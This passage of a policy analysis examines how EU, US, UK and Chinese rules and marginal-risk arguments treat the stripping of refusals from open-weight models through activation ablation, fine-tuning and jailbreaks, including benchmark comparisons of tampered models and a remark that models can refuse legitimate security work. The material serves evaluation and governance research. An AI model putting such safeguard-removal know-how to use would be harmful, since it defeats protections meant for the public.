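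Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the exemption for free and open-source releases does not cover models with systemic risk. But many open-weight models fall below the compute threshold for systemic risk. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 7 × 10²³ operations. Most of the models researchers have used to study refusal ablation are about this size or smaller.

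The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to meet the duties for systemic-risk models. Independent experts drafted it, and signing it is voluntary. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts say they expected the safety chapter to cover only 5 to 15 companies. They warn that hundreds of models could cross the training threshold within a few years.

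A company that declines to sign the Code must still obey the Act, but it can show compliance in another way, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Code also states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

### Matching what a misuser could do

Signatories agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation, which means drawing out as much of a model's ability as they can. The Code's examples include more computing time, better tools, prompt engineering and fine-tuning. Testers must at least match the elicitation abilities of the misusers in the company's own risk scenarios.

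This standard is demanding for an open-weight model because someone who wants to misuse it can download a copy that no longer refuses. Testers who leave the refusals in place will get less out of the model than that person would. The Code also asks companies to give testers enough engineering support to find refusals that artificially lower capability scores, but it does not prescribe how to remove them. A team that successfully trains the refusals away has matched an attacker who ablates them.

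The company writes the risk scenarios, however, and could describe an attacker who only types prompts. That would be hard to defend for an open-weight release, because the Code lists a model's release strategy and its "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" among the possible sources of systemic risk. The company must also send the AI Office, the Commission department that oversees these models, a report comparing the risks with safeguards in place and with the model fully elicited. This comparison is close to the safety gap that Dombrowski and colleagues measured, and a company could not make it properly without removing the model's refusals.

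### Safeguards under attack

The Code requires safeguards to withstand deliberate attacks well enough, given how the company distributes the model. It gives fine-tuning and jailbreaking as examples of such attacks, and repeats them when it describes how to test safeguards. These are only examples, but a company could test against those two attacks and no others.

The better reading of the Code is that a company relying on refusals to justify an open-weight release should also test against refusal ablation. The Code calls for state-of-the-art techniques and for companies to consider how far people have already circumvented or deactivated their safeguards. Refusal ablation has been public knowledge since 2024, and people already share ablated models. However, the Code's wording is general, and the AI Office could accept a narrower interpretation.

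The required depth of testing depends on how much the release decision relies on the safeguard. If a company can show that a model is not dangerous even without refusals, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss, it has less reason to measure how well the refusals resist attacks. The Code still requires a safety margin for abilities that the company's tests missed and for safeguards that someone later disables, but it does not set the size.

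### What evaluators may see and change

Under the Code, evaluation teams should have adequate access to the model, including "as appropriate" its activations and gradients, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code does not specify whether testers may change the activations or only read them.

The same standard applies to independent outside evaluators, whom signatories must normally involve. A signatory can go without them if its model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it looked for evaluators early and found none who were qualified.

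Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the Code leaves "appropriate" access undefined in practice. Its glossary allows an appropriate measure to follow best practice, the state of the art or a more innovative method. They propose a level of access for each:

| Standard in the Code | Proposed access to the model |
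|---|---|
| Best practice | Prompts and answers only |
| State of the art | Limited access to internals, such as some activations or output probabilities |
| More innovative | Full access to activations and gradients, with the ability to fine-tune |

If the AI Office accepted this reading, a company could restrict outside testers to prompts and still meet the minimum standard. Charnock and colleagues suggest full access when a model is much more capable than earlier ones, or when the decision to deploy depends on the test results. Publishing weights probably fits the second case, because the company cannot reverse the decision.

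### How the Code treats published weights

The Code allows signatories to release a model by publishing its weights, and it adjusts some duties accordingly. Signatories must protect the weights from theft only until they publish them. These provisions don't require them to protect a model at all if a more capable one is already available for download.

After release, signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. Publishing the weights is one acceptable way to provide access, and it gives evaluators the official version to ablate themselves. If a signatory has also made a version that never refuses, it should let evaluators use that too, which it can do through a private interface without publishing a second set of weights.

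A company may skip some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has assessed before, but only if no known difference in safeguards could materially raise the risk. If a company first hosts a model and later publishes the same weights, the benchmark scores would be identical. But publication removes the safeguards that depend on hosting, so the assessment of the hosted version should not carry over.

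The Code's remedies work better for hosted models than for open-weight ones. The Code suggests watching software repositories and public forums for patterns of use, which could lead a company to edited copies of its model. If those copies undermine the company's case that the risk is acceptable, the company has to update its report to the AI Office. It may also have to withdraw or recall the model, but neither step would remove private copies. Staged access, which the Code also suggests, is more useful because the company holds back the weights at first and can still decide not to release them.

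### The Commission's power to edit a model

European Commission officials have clearer authority to edit activations than the Code gives outside evaluators. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance or investigate systemic risks, and it can fine a company that refuses access. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists what the Commission can demand, including the weights and "access to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model".

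The regulation does not define "system state", but activations are the most obvious example of something that changes during an interaction and that a tester could modify. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation and can be as extensive as that of the company's own employees. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can require the company to switch off logging that would record their work.

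This regulation is binding and has been in force since 10 August 2026. It allows officials to test with activation edits but does not require them or the developer to do so. This permission adds little once the weights are public, because the Commission can download them like anyone else.

Another power in the regulation could matter more for an open-weight model, because it could stop a release before people download the weights. In urgent cases, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the company has broken the Act. Poor results under refusal ablation would not be enough on their own, since the Act does not require refusals to survive every edit. The Commission would need evidence of a breach, such as a company relying on safeguards it had not properly tested.

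### The United States

The most detailed American guidance is NIST's voluntary *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). It still appears to be a draft, the second public version of which came out in January 2025. That draft relies partly on a 2023 executive order that President Trump rescinded in January 2025 (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025).

The draft describes an attacker with white-box access more fully than the EU's Code does. The draft covers models that "could be easily modified to exhibit" dangerous abilities, even if the developer has added safeguards to block those abilities. To measure capability, testers should get the best performance they can through prompts, software, fine-tuning "or other means". If an attacker could spend more effort than the testers did, the developer should allow for the difference when interpreting the results.

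NIST's draft guidance recommends that testers of safeguards consider every level of access an attacker might have, from a programming interface to the model's parameters, and then find the lowest level at which an attack succeeds. With a typical open-weight model, that could mean trying prompts first and then an activation edit. The draft leaves the choice of technique open, so testers may use activation edits, but it does not specifically call for them.

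NIST's draft guidance also advises developers to consider whether ways around a safeguard may become public, and how quickly they could fix the problem. Developers can't fix copies of open weights that people already have. The draft suggests offering a model through a hosted interface before publishing its weights.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is binding. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The law does not prescribe particular attacks, so it requires a company to test its open-weight models with edited activations only if the company's framework commits to such tests.

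The law mentions modified models mainly in its rules for counting computing power. A developer must include the computing power used for its later fine-tuning and other material changes in the total. Refusal ablation uses almost no computing power compared with training, so an edited model could behave very differently while its total stayed practically the same.

### The United Kingdom and China

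British guidance on open weights is only advisory, because the UK AI Security Institute has no regulation to enforce. The institute's August 2025 paper on open-weight risks recommends full-access audits and worst-case fine-tuning tests, but it doesn't make testing against activation edits a condition of release.

UK AISI is also sceptical of safeguards that are said to resist tampering. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says attackers can undo current methods in minutes with a few dozen training examples. That is a reason to test such a safeguard before relying on it, but the evidence is about fine-tuning, not activation edits.

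China's binding rules on generative AI services date from 2023 and apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues found that the rules focus more on content control, intellectual property and users' rights than on testing advanced models for unexpected behaviour. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has since published broader guidance. Version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, introduced principles for grading risks and expanded the measures for each stage of a system's life, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. TC260 published version 3.0 in September 2026.

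### Would a required edit be proportionate?

To make activation edits compulsory in safety evaluations, the EU would have to satisfy the principle of proportionality, which limits what its regulators may demand. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) work out what the principle means for tests of AI models. Several of them work at the AI Office but write in a personal capacity.

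A required evaluation must meet three conditions. It must be suitable, meaning that it provides enough information about the risk. It must be necessary, meaning that no less burdensome evaluation would be at least as effective. It must also be balanced, meaning that its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit. These conditions limit what the regulator can require, and a developer may still run any test it likes.

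#### Is the result informative?

Mougan and colleagues judge how informative an evaluation is by whether it is realistic, sensitive, specific and rigorous. Refusal ablation is realistic for open-weight models because people already use it. Its sensitivity, or ability to detect meaningful differences, depends on what the testers measure.

In tests by Dombrowski and colleagues, two of the Llama models refused almost nothing after ablation. If nearly every model with ordinary refusal training gives a similar result, a regulator learns little by making each developer count refusals again. The count is informative when a developer claims that its safeguard resists tampering, because such safeguards vary widely in how well they work.

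A refusal count is also not very specific to the risk, because a model can comply and still give useless answers. Testers learn more about the risk by giving the ablated model a dangerous task, or a safe substitute, and measuring how well it performs. Requiring that test would have a stronger legal basis than requiring only the count.

#### Is there a lighter test?

The necessity condition does not always favour the developer who wants to skip the edit. It depends on what the regulator is trying to find out:

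| What the regulator wants to know | How ablation compares with malicious fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| What the model can do once it stops refusing | Ablation is usually lighter and often removes refusals more thoroughly |
| What an attacker could achieve by training the model further | Only fine-tuning can add skills; ablation adds little if the refusals are already gone |
| Whether the safeguards withstand an attacker with few resources | Fine-tuning is a poor substitute, because a safeguard can resist it and fail under ablation |

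In the first case, proportionality could count against requiring fine-tuning, since the lighter method may work at least as well. In the second, a developer that has already fine-tuned its model and confirmed that it no longer refuses can reasonably object to a separate ablation test. That objection fails in the third case, as the SEAM results showed.

Che and colleagues' optimised activation perturbations took more computing power than their fine-tuning attacks, so a regulator could not assume that every activation edit needs less computing power than fine-tuning.

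#### Is the burden too great?

Mougan and colleagues consider both the resources a test takes and how much it intrudes on the company's business. Refusal ablation on a small model takes few resources because it needs no training. It also intrudes little, because testers handle weights that the company is about to publish.

Very large models are harder to ablate, as Dombrowski and colleagues found with Llama 405B, and a regulator could not fairly demand a result that competent testers failed to get. But Mougan and colleagues measure burden against the provider's capacity. A company that has trained a model with hundreds of billions of parameters already has the hardware to run it, but an outside laboratory may not, which is a reason for the developer to provide hardware to outside testers. Mougan and colleagues would also give less weight to a company's self-imposed constraints, which might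 include a rushed release date.

To keep the burden down, they recommend starting with inexpensive tests and moving to harder ones only if the results are unclear or worrying. For example, they compare three tests of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The lightest, HonestCyberEval, points the model to the code that contains the flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in a real attack, while one that passes would go on to BountyBench or CyberGym, which are more realistic but take more work to run.

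If a model fails because it refuses, as the released gpt-oss did on OpenAI's Gryphon test, a regulator using this approach could mistake the low score for inability and end testing too soon. Ablation is therefore most useful at the first, inexpensive stage, before anyone treats a low score as reassuring. If the ablated model still clearly fails, the regulator can decide whether further training might supply the missing skill and whether that possibility justifies a more expensive test.

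Mougan and colleagues treat open-source availability as an early sign of risk that can influence which test a regulator chooses. They add that the precautionary principle, which also binds EU authorities, favors continuing to test until evaluators are confident enough in their estimate. They acknowledge that there is no agreed method for measuring how informative a test is or weighing that against its burden. A regulator that required tests with activation edits today would have to justify the choice case by case.

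## How marginal-risk arguments treat tampering

A developer can accept that attackers will strip a model's refusals and still defend publishing it, because attackers could do the same to models that are already available. This defence is based on marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what already exists. Its strength depends on which existing models the developer compares the new one with, and on whether testers tamper with those models too.

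### Six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed assessing one kind of misuse at a time, in six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including how someone would carry it out, who they are and what resources they have.
2. Estimate the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm people can already do without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and criminal laws.
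4. Look for evidence of what open-weight models add, given that risk and those defences.
5. Judge how easily society could defend itself against the addition, allowing for new defences that themselves use AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve.

The second and third steps keep evaluators from blaming open-weight models for harm that would happen anyway. For example, a language model may give accurate information about a dangerous pathogen, but some of that information is already on the internet. An email filter can catch a phishing message whether a person or a model wrote it.

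Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They concluded that none of the six was enough by itself to show that open-weight models had increased the risk, but they didn't conclude that the studies were wrong.

Marginal-risk arguments can also count against a release. Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws but considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Tampering was a large part of the problem with images. People fine-tuned open-weight image models to depict a particular person, and once someone shared such a model, others could use it without expertise.

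The framework has no separate step for tampering. Tampering belongs in the description of the attacker, but it also changes the existing risk, because attackers who can edit a new model can also edit older ones. Kapoor and colleagues note that users can fine-tune away a model's safety training, but they do not explain how this affects the comparison between the new model's risk and the existing risk.

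### NTIA's three conditions

In 2024 the US telecommunications agency NTIA made marginal risk the basis for its policy recommendations on open-weight models. It counted a risk as marginal only if the risk met three conditions:

- It is greater when a powerful model's weights are public than when they are private.
- It is greater than the risk from other technologies, such as search engines, and from less powerful AI models.
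- It comes from future releases, over and above the models whose weights are already public.

A customer of a hosted model can't edit its activations, so the ease of removing refusals counts against public weights under the first of these conditions. It counts much less under the third, because people can already remove refusals from published models. Together, the conditions imply that a new model adds risk only to the extent that an attacker could do more with a tampered version of it than with a tampered version of an older model.

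NTIA added that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another unsafe model. It also said that researchers mostly study models that are already public, so evidence that would justify withholding a model may appear only after its release. A developer can avoid some of this delay by tampering with its own model before release, when no one else has the weights.

### The case for release

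If anyone can already download a capable model and remove its refusals, a new model of similar ability gives attackers nothing new. Keeping it private would prevent no attacks and would deprive researchers, companies and people defending computer networks of a useful tool. Tse and colleagues accept this principle, and consider the added risk minimal if a release only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and easy to get.

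The argument is especially strong against a test that only counts refusals after ablation, since most existing models would do badly on it too.

If attackers choose the most useful option they have, the argument amounts to a simple formula:

added capability = the larger of 0 and (new model after tampering − best existing option after tampering)

The result can't be negative, because publishing a weak model does not take stronger ones away from attackers.

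A developer who makes a marginal-risk argument still needs to run the tampering test. The argument holds only if the new model is no more useful to an attacker than the old ones once someone has tampered with all of them, and the developer can't establish that by testing the models only as released.

### Tampering on both sides of the comparison

In an invented example, a new model scores 20 on a harmful task as released and 60 after tampering. The best existing open-weight model scores 15 as released and 55 after tampering. The table gives the new model's score minus the existing model's.

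| Invented figures | Old model as released (15) | Old model after tampering (55) |
|---|---|---|
| New model as released (20) | +5 | −35 |
| New model after tampering (60) | +45 | +5 |

The new model scores 5 points higher than the old one whether testers tamper with both models or with neither. If they tamper only with the new model, it appears to add 45 points, although attackers could already get 40 of those by tampering with the old one. If they tamper only with the old model, the new one appears 35 points less dangerous, although it would give attackers 5 points more. Opponents of a release might be tempted to use the first of these mismatched comparisons, and the developer the second.

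The two fair comparisons agree here only because tampering adds 40 points to each model. If tampering raised the new model to 80, the models would differ by 5 points as released and 25 after tampering. Comparing released versions treats the models equally but can miss a skill that the new model's refusals hide.

Testers also have to decide what counts as the same amount of tampering. Using one technique on both models can be unfair, because a safeguard may block refusal ablation on one of them and an attacker would then switch to another technique. A fairer comparison allows the same time and money for each model and keeps the best result for each. To save work on the older models, testers can sometimes start from a published copy that has already been edited.

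The formula also limits the value of a tamper-resistant safeguard. If a safeguard held the new model at 20 under every attack, attackers would still reach 55 with the old model, only 5 points less than with the new model unprotected. If the unprotected new model would have reached 80, the same safeguard would reduce the attackers' score by 25 points. Tamper resistance and testing it with activation edits therefore matter most for a model well ahead of everything already published.

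### Mismatches in real assessments

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss contains mismatches in both directions. Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had for earlier releases, because a company can do little once the weights are public. Their main comparison resembles the +45 in the example, because they fine-tuned gpt-oss but not its rivals. However, they used jailbreaks to get past the rivals' refusals.

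The mismatch is reversed on the Gryphon test, where the released gpt-oss's score of zero reflects refusals but its rivals' scores do not. Comparing only these scores would wrongly suggest that gpt-oss was far less capable than its rivals.

Wallace and colleagues also compared the released gpt-oss, without web browsing, with the other open-weight models. On most tests, at least one of them scored about as well. This is the closest the study comes to a like-for-like comparison, but it does not measure what tampering would add to each model.

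The models were not prepared equally, so the tests where the fine-tuned gpt-oss came out ahead are hard to interpret. Its lead over DeepSeek R1-0528 on SecureBio's tests could reflect its extra training. Its lead on TroubleshootingBench is more convincing because even the original gpt-oss beat its rivals there.

New rival models also came out while OpenAI was testing. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 were released too late for SecureBio's tests, so those results compare gpt-oss with an outdated baseline.

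CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 has a different problem. For the capability tests, CAISI removed the closed models' outer safeguards but left every model's refusal training in place. This was a reasonable way to compare skills, since GLM-5.2 has no outer safeguards when someone runs it privately. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Claude Mythos Preview scored 57%.

These scores do not show what GLM-5.2 added for attackers, because the public could not use the private models in that condition. An attacker would probably have got less out of GPT-5.5 than CAISI did. Removing GLM-5.2's refusals might have raised its score, but probably not by much, since it did not refuse tasks of this kind. The larger error is in the private models' scores, and it makes the open-weight release look less important than it was.

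### Private models as a baseline

Developers often compare an open-weight model with the best private ones, but outsiders cannot remove a private model's safeguards by editing it, so its full ability is a poor measure of what attackers already have. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that these two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. It tested them with their hacking safeguards disabled and warns that the results do not reflect public use. An open-weight model with the same ability could add a great deal of risk even though these two private models had it first.

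OpenAI's biology comparison measured gpt-oss against a version of o3 that does not refuse, which the public cannot use. Wallace and colleagues treated that version as an upper limit on what someone could get from o3 through jailbreaks or by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. Comparing gpt-oss with that upper limit gives only a lower limit on the added risk, but a developer needs an upper limit to argue that a release is safe.

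The comparison with o3 works better as a measure of absolute capability. Since OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" level, a model that performs worse than o3 is probably below that level too, regardless of who can use o3.

Supporters of the private baseline can fairly reply that hosted models are not secure either. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a hosted release is safe and recommend examining how well its protections work. NTIA notes that people jailbreak hosted models or remove their safeguards through fine-tuning services, but adds that open-weight models have far fewer safeguards. The most relevant baseline is what a determined customer can get from a hosted model with all its protections running.

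In the invented example, suppose a private model scores 65 without safeguards, but outsiders can get at most 30 from it. The tampered new model scores 60, which is 5 points below the first figure and 30 above the second. Attackers can already get 55 from the old open-weight model, so the new release adds 5 points, and neither private figure decides the matter. Without the old model, the release would look harmless compared with the first private figure and serious compared with the second.

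### How far open-weight models trail

The gap between open-weight and private models indicates how far a new open-weight release could surpass existing ones. The UK AI Security Institute's study of hacking skills found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched February's Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks. On simulated networks, it matched only the older Opus 4.5. The institute considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks to test on.

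Other researchers have measured the gap between open-weight and private models more recently or on broader tests. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into an index of general capability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch's separate index for hacking. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days that open-weight models took to match private models' scores.

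| Measure | Open-weight model | Time behind private models |
|---|---|---|
| Short hacking tasks, UK AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Short hacking tasks, UK AI Security Institute | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| Simulated networks, UK AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Hacking index, Barry | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| General index, Epoch AI | Average of the best since January 2026 | 4 months |
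| General comparison, Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| General comparison, Raschka | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

The tests differ too much for these figures to show a trend. The tests also measure the models largely as their developers released them. The UK AI Security Institute made no special effort to elicit the open-weight models' full capabilities and thinks it slightly underestimated them. It cautions that its results do not extend to other skills, so they can't substitute for a comparison in biology.

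Models with equal scores can also differ in price, so a release that adds no skill can still add risk if it makes the same skill much cheaper. One attempt at a simulated network cost the institute about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro did worse on the network, but an attacker could make about seventy attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

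Marginal risk can also be expressed as time, using this gap. If another developer would publish an equally capable model four months later, a release brings the danger forward by four months. The UK AI Security Institute treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare before the same abilities become available without safeguards, so an early release shortens that time. However, the rival model may not arrive on schedule. The institute says its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

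### When each release becomes the next baseline

Small increases in risk can accumulate. In the invented example, the best existing open-weight model scores 55 after tampering. If five developers each release a model that scores 5 points higher than the previous one, the last model scores 80. A rule that permits increases of up to 10 points would permit all five releases, even if everyone had agreed beforehand that 80 was too dangerous.

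Open-weight models have recently improved much faster than that. In August, Z.ai reported an ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3 that was 30 points above GLM-5.2's June score, but only 22 points above the July UK AISI / CAISI result for Kimi K3. The next developer can use GLM-5.3's score as its baseline.

Wallace and colleagues warn that successive open-weight releases could reach dangerous levels even if no single release is a large step, and they recommend considering a model's absolute risk as well as its marginal risk. Tse and colleagues likewise want developers to periodically review whether accumulated progress calls for a different release threshold.

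Another of Tse and colleagues' recommendations could let the increases accumulate. They would require the most intensive testing for open-weight models that surpass the best private models, standardised tests for those that match them, and lighter measures for those well behind. If open-weight models stay four months behind, none would ever qualify for the most intensive testing under this rule, however dangerous they became. Evaluators would have to rely on the framework's separate limits on dangerous capabilities instead.

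A fixed baseline, such as the models of 2024, has the opposite fault because it would attribute to the newest release abilities that attackers already have and would keep if that release were withheld. A comparison with current models shows what one more release would change, and a fixed limit shows whether open-weight models as a group have become too dangerous, but both require scores from models that have been tampered with.

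Özcan and colleagues observe that when one company considers a model too dangerous to publish, another can publish a similar one with minimal evaluation. Developers may feel that a fixed limit is pointless if their rivals ignore it, since holding back may then achieve little beyond a delay. But if every developer reasons this way, none has a reason to stop, and each release makes the next easier to justify. Özcan and colleagues would base decisions on demonstrated safety instead of precedent.

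### What defenders gain

Open weights help defenders as well as attackers. Tse and colleagues point out that defenders can run and adapt an open-weight model on their own systems, use it to look for flaws or respond to incidents, and depend less on a few companies. Removing refusals may help them too, since a model can refuse legitimate security work that resembles an attack.

Kapoor and colleagues rated the added risk from automated searches for software flaws as low partly because they expected defenders to benefit. Defenders have better access to their own systems and can repair flaws before anyone exploits them. But they made this judgment in early 2024, when they knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated such searches with open-weight models. They also assumed that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools, invest in using them, and keep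 their advantage as models improved. The rapid progress since then is a reason to recheck those assumptions.

Benefits need the same like-for-like comparison as risks. If a new model adds only 5 points to what attackers can do, it may add equally little to what defenders can do with the same skill, because they can also use the older models. A developer who claims a large benefit and a negligible risk from one skill has to explain the difference. Early access for defenders could be one explanation, as with GLM-5.3's two-week delay. Tse and colleagues expect the net effect to depend on whether defences spread faster than open-weight models improve and reach attackers.

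Kapoor and colleagues say their framework provides no way to weigh benefits against risks and does not cover risks that nobody has foreseen.

### Whether the help makes a difference

A higher score after tampering matters only if it gives an attacker real help. Kapoor and colleagues cite two early studies in which language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet. They add that information may not be the main obstacle.

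In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. If the same were true of current models, removing refusals would give a novice little practical help in the laboratory, and a lead of a few points on a written test could exaggerate the danger.

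However, the models in that trial are now more than a year old, and the best open-weight models have probably overtaken them in general ability. A trial of this size can also miss a modest effect, and its result may not apply to people with scientific training. Casper and colleagues still consider it unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with private ones. To inform a release decision, a trial could give one group of novices the new model and another group the best existing open-weight model, both with refusals removed.
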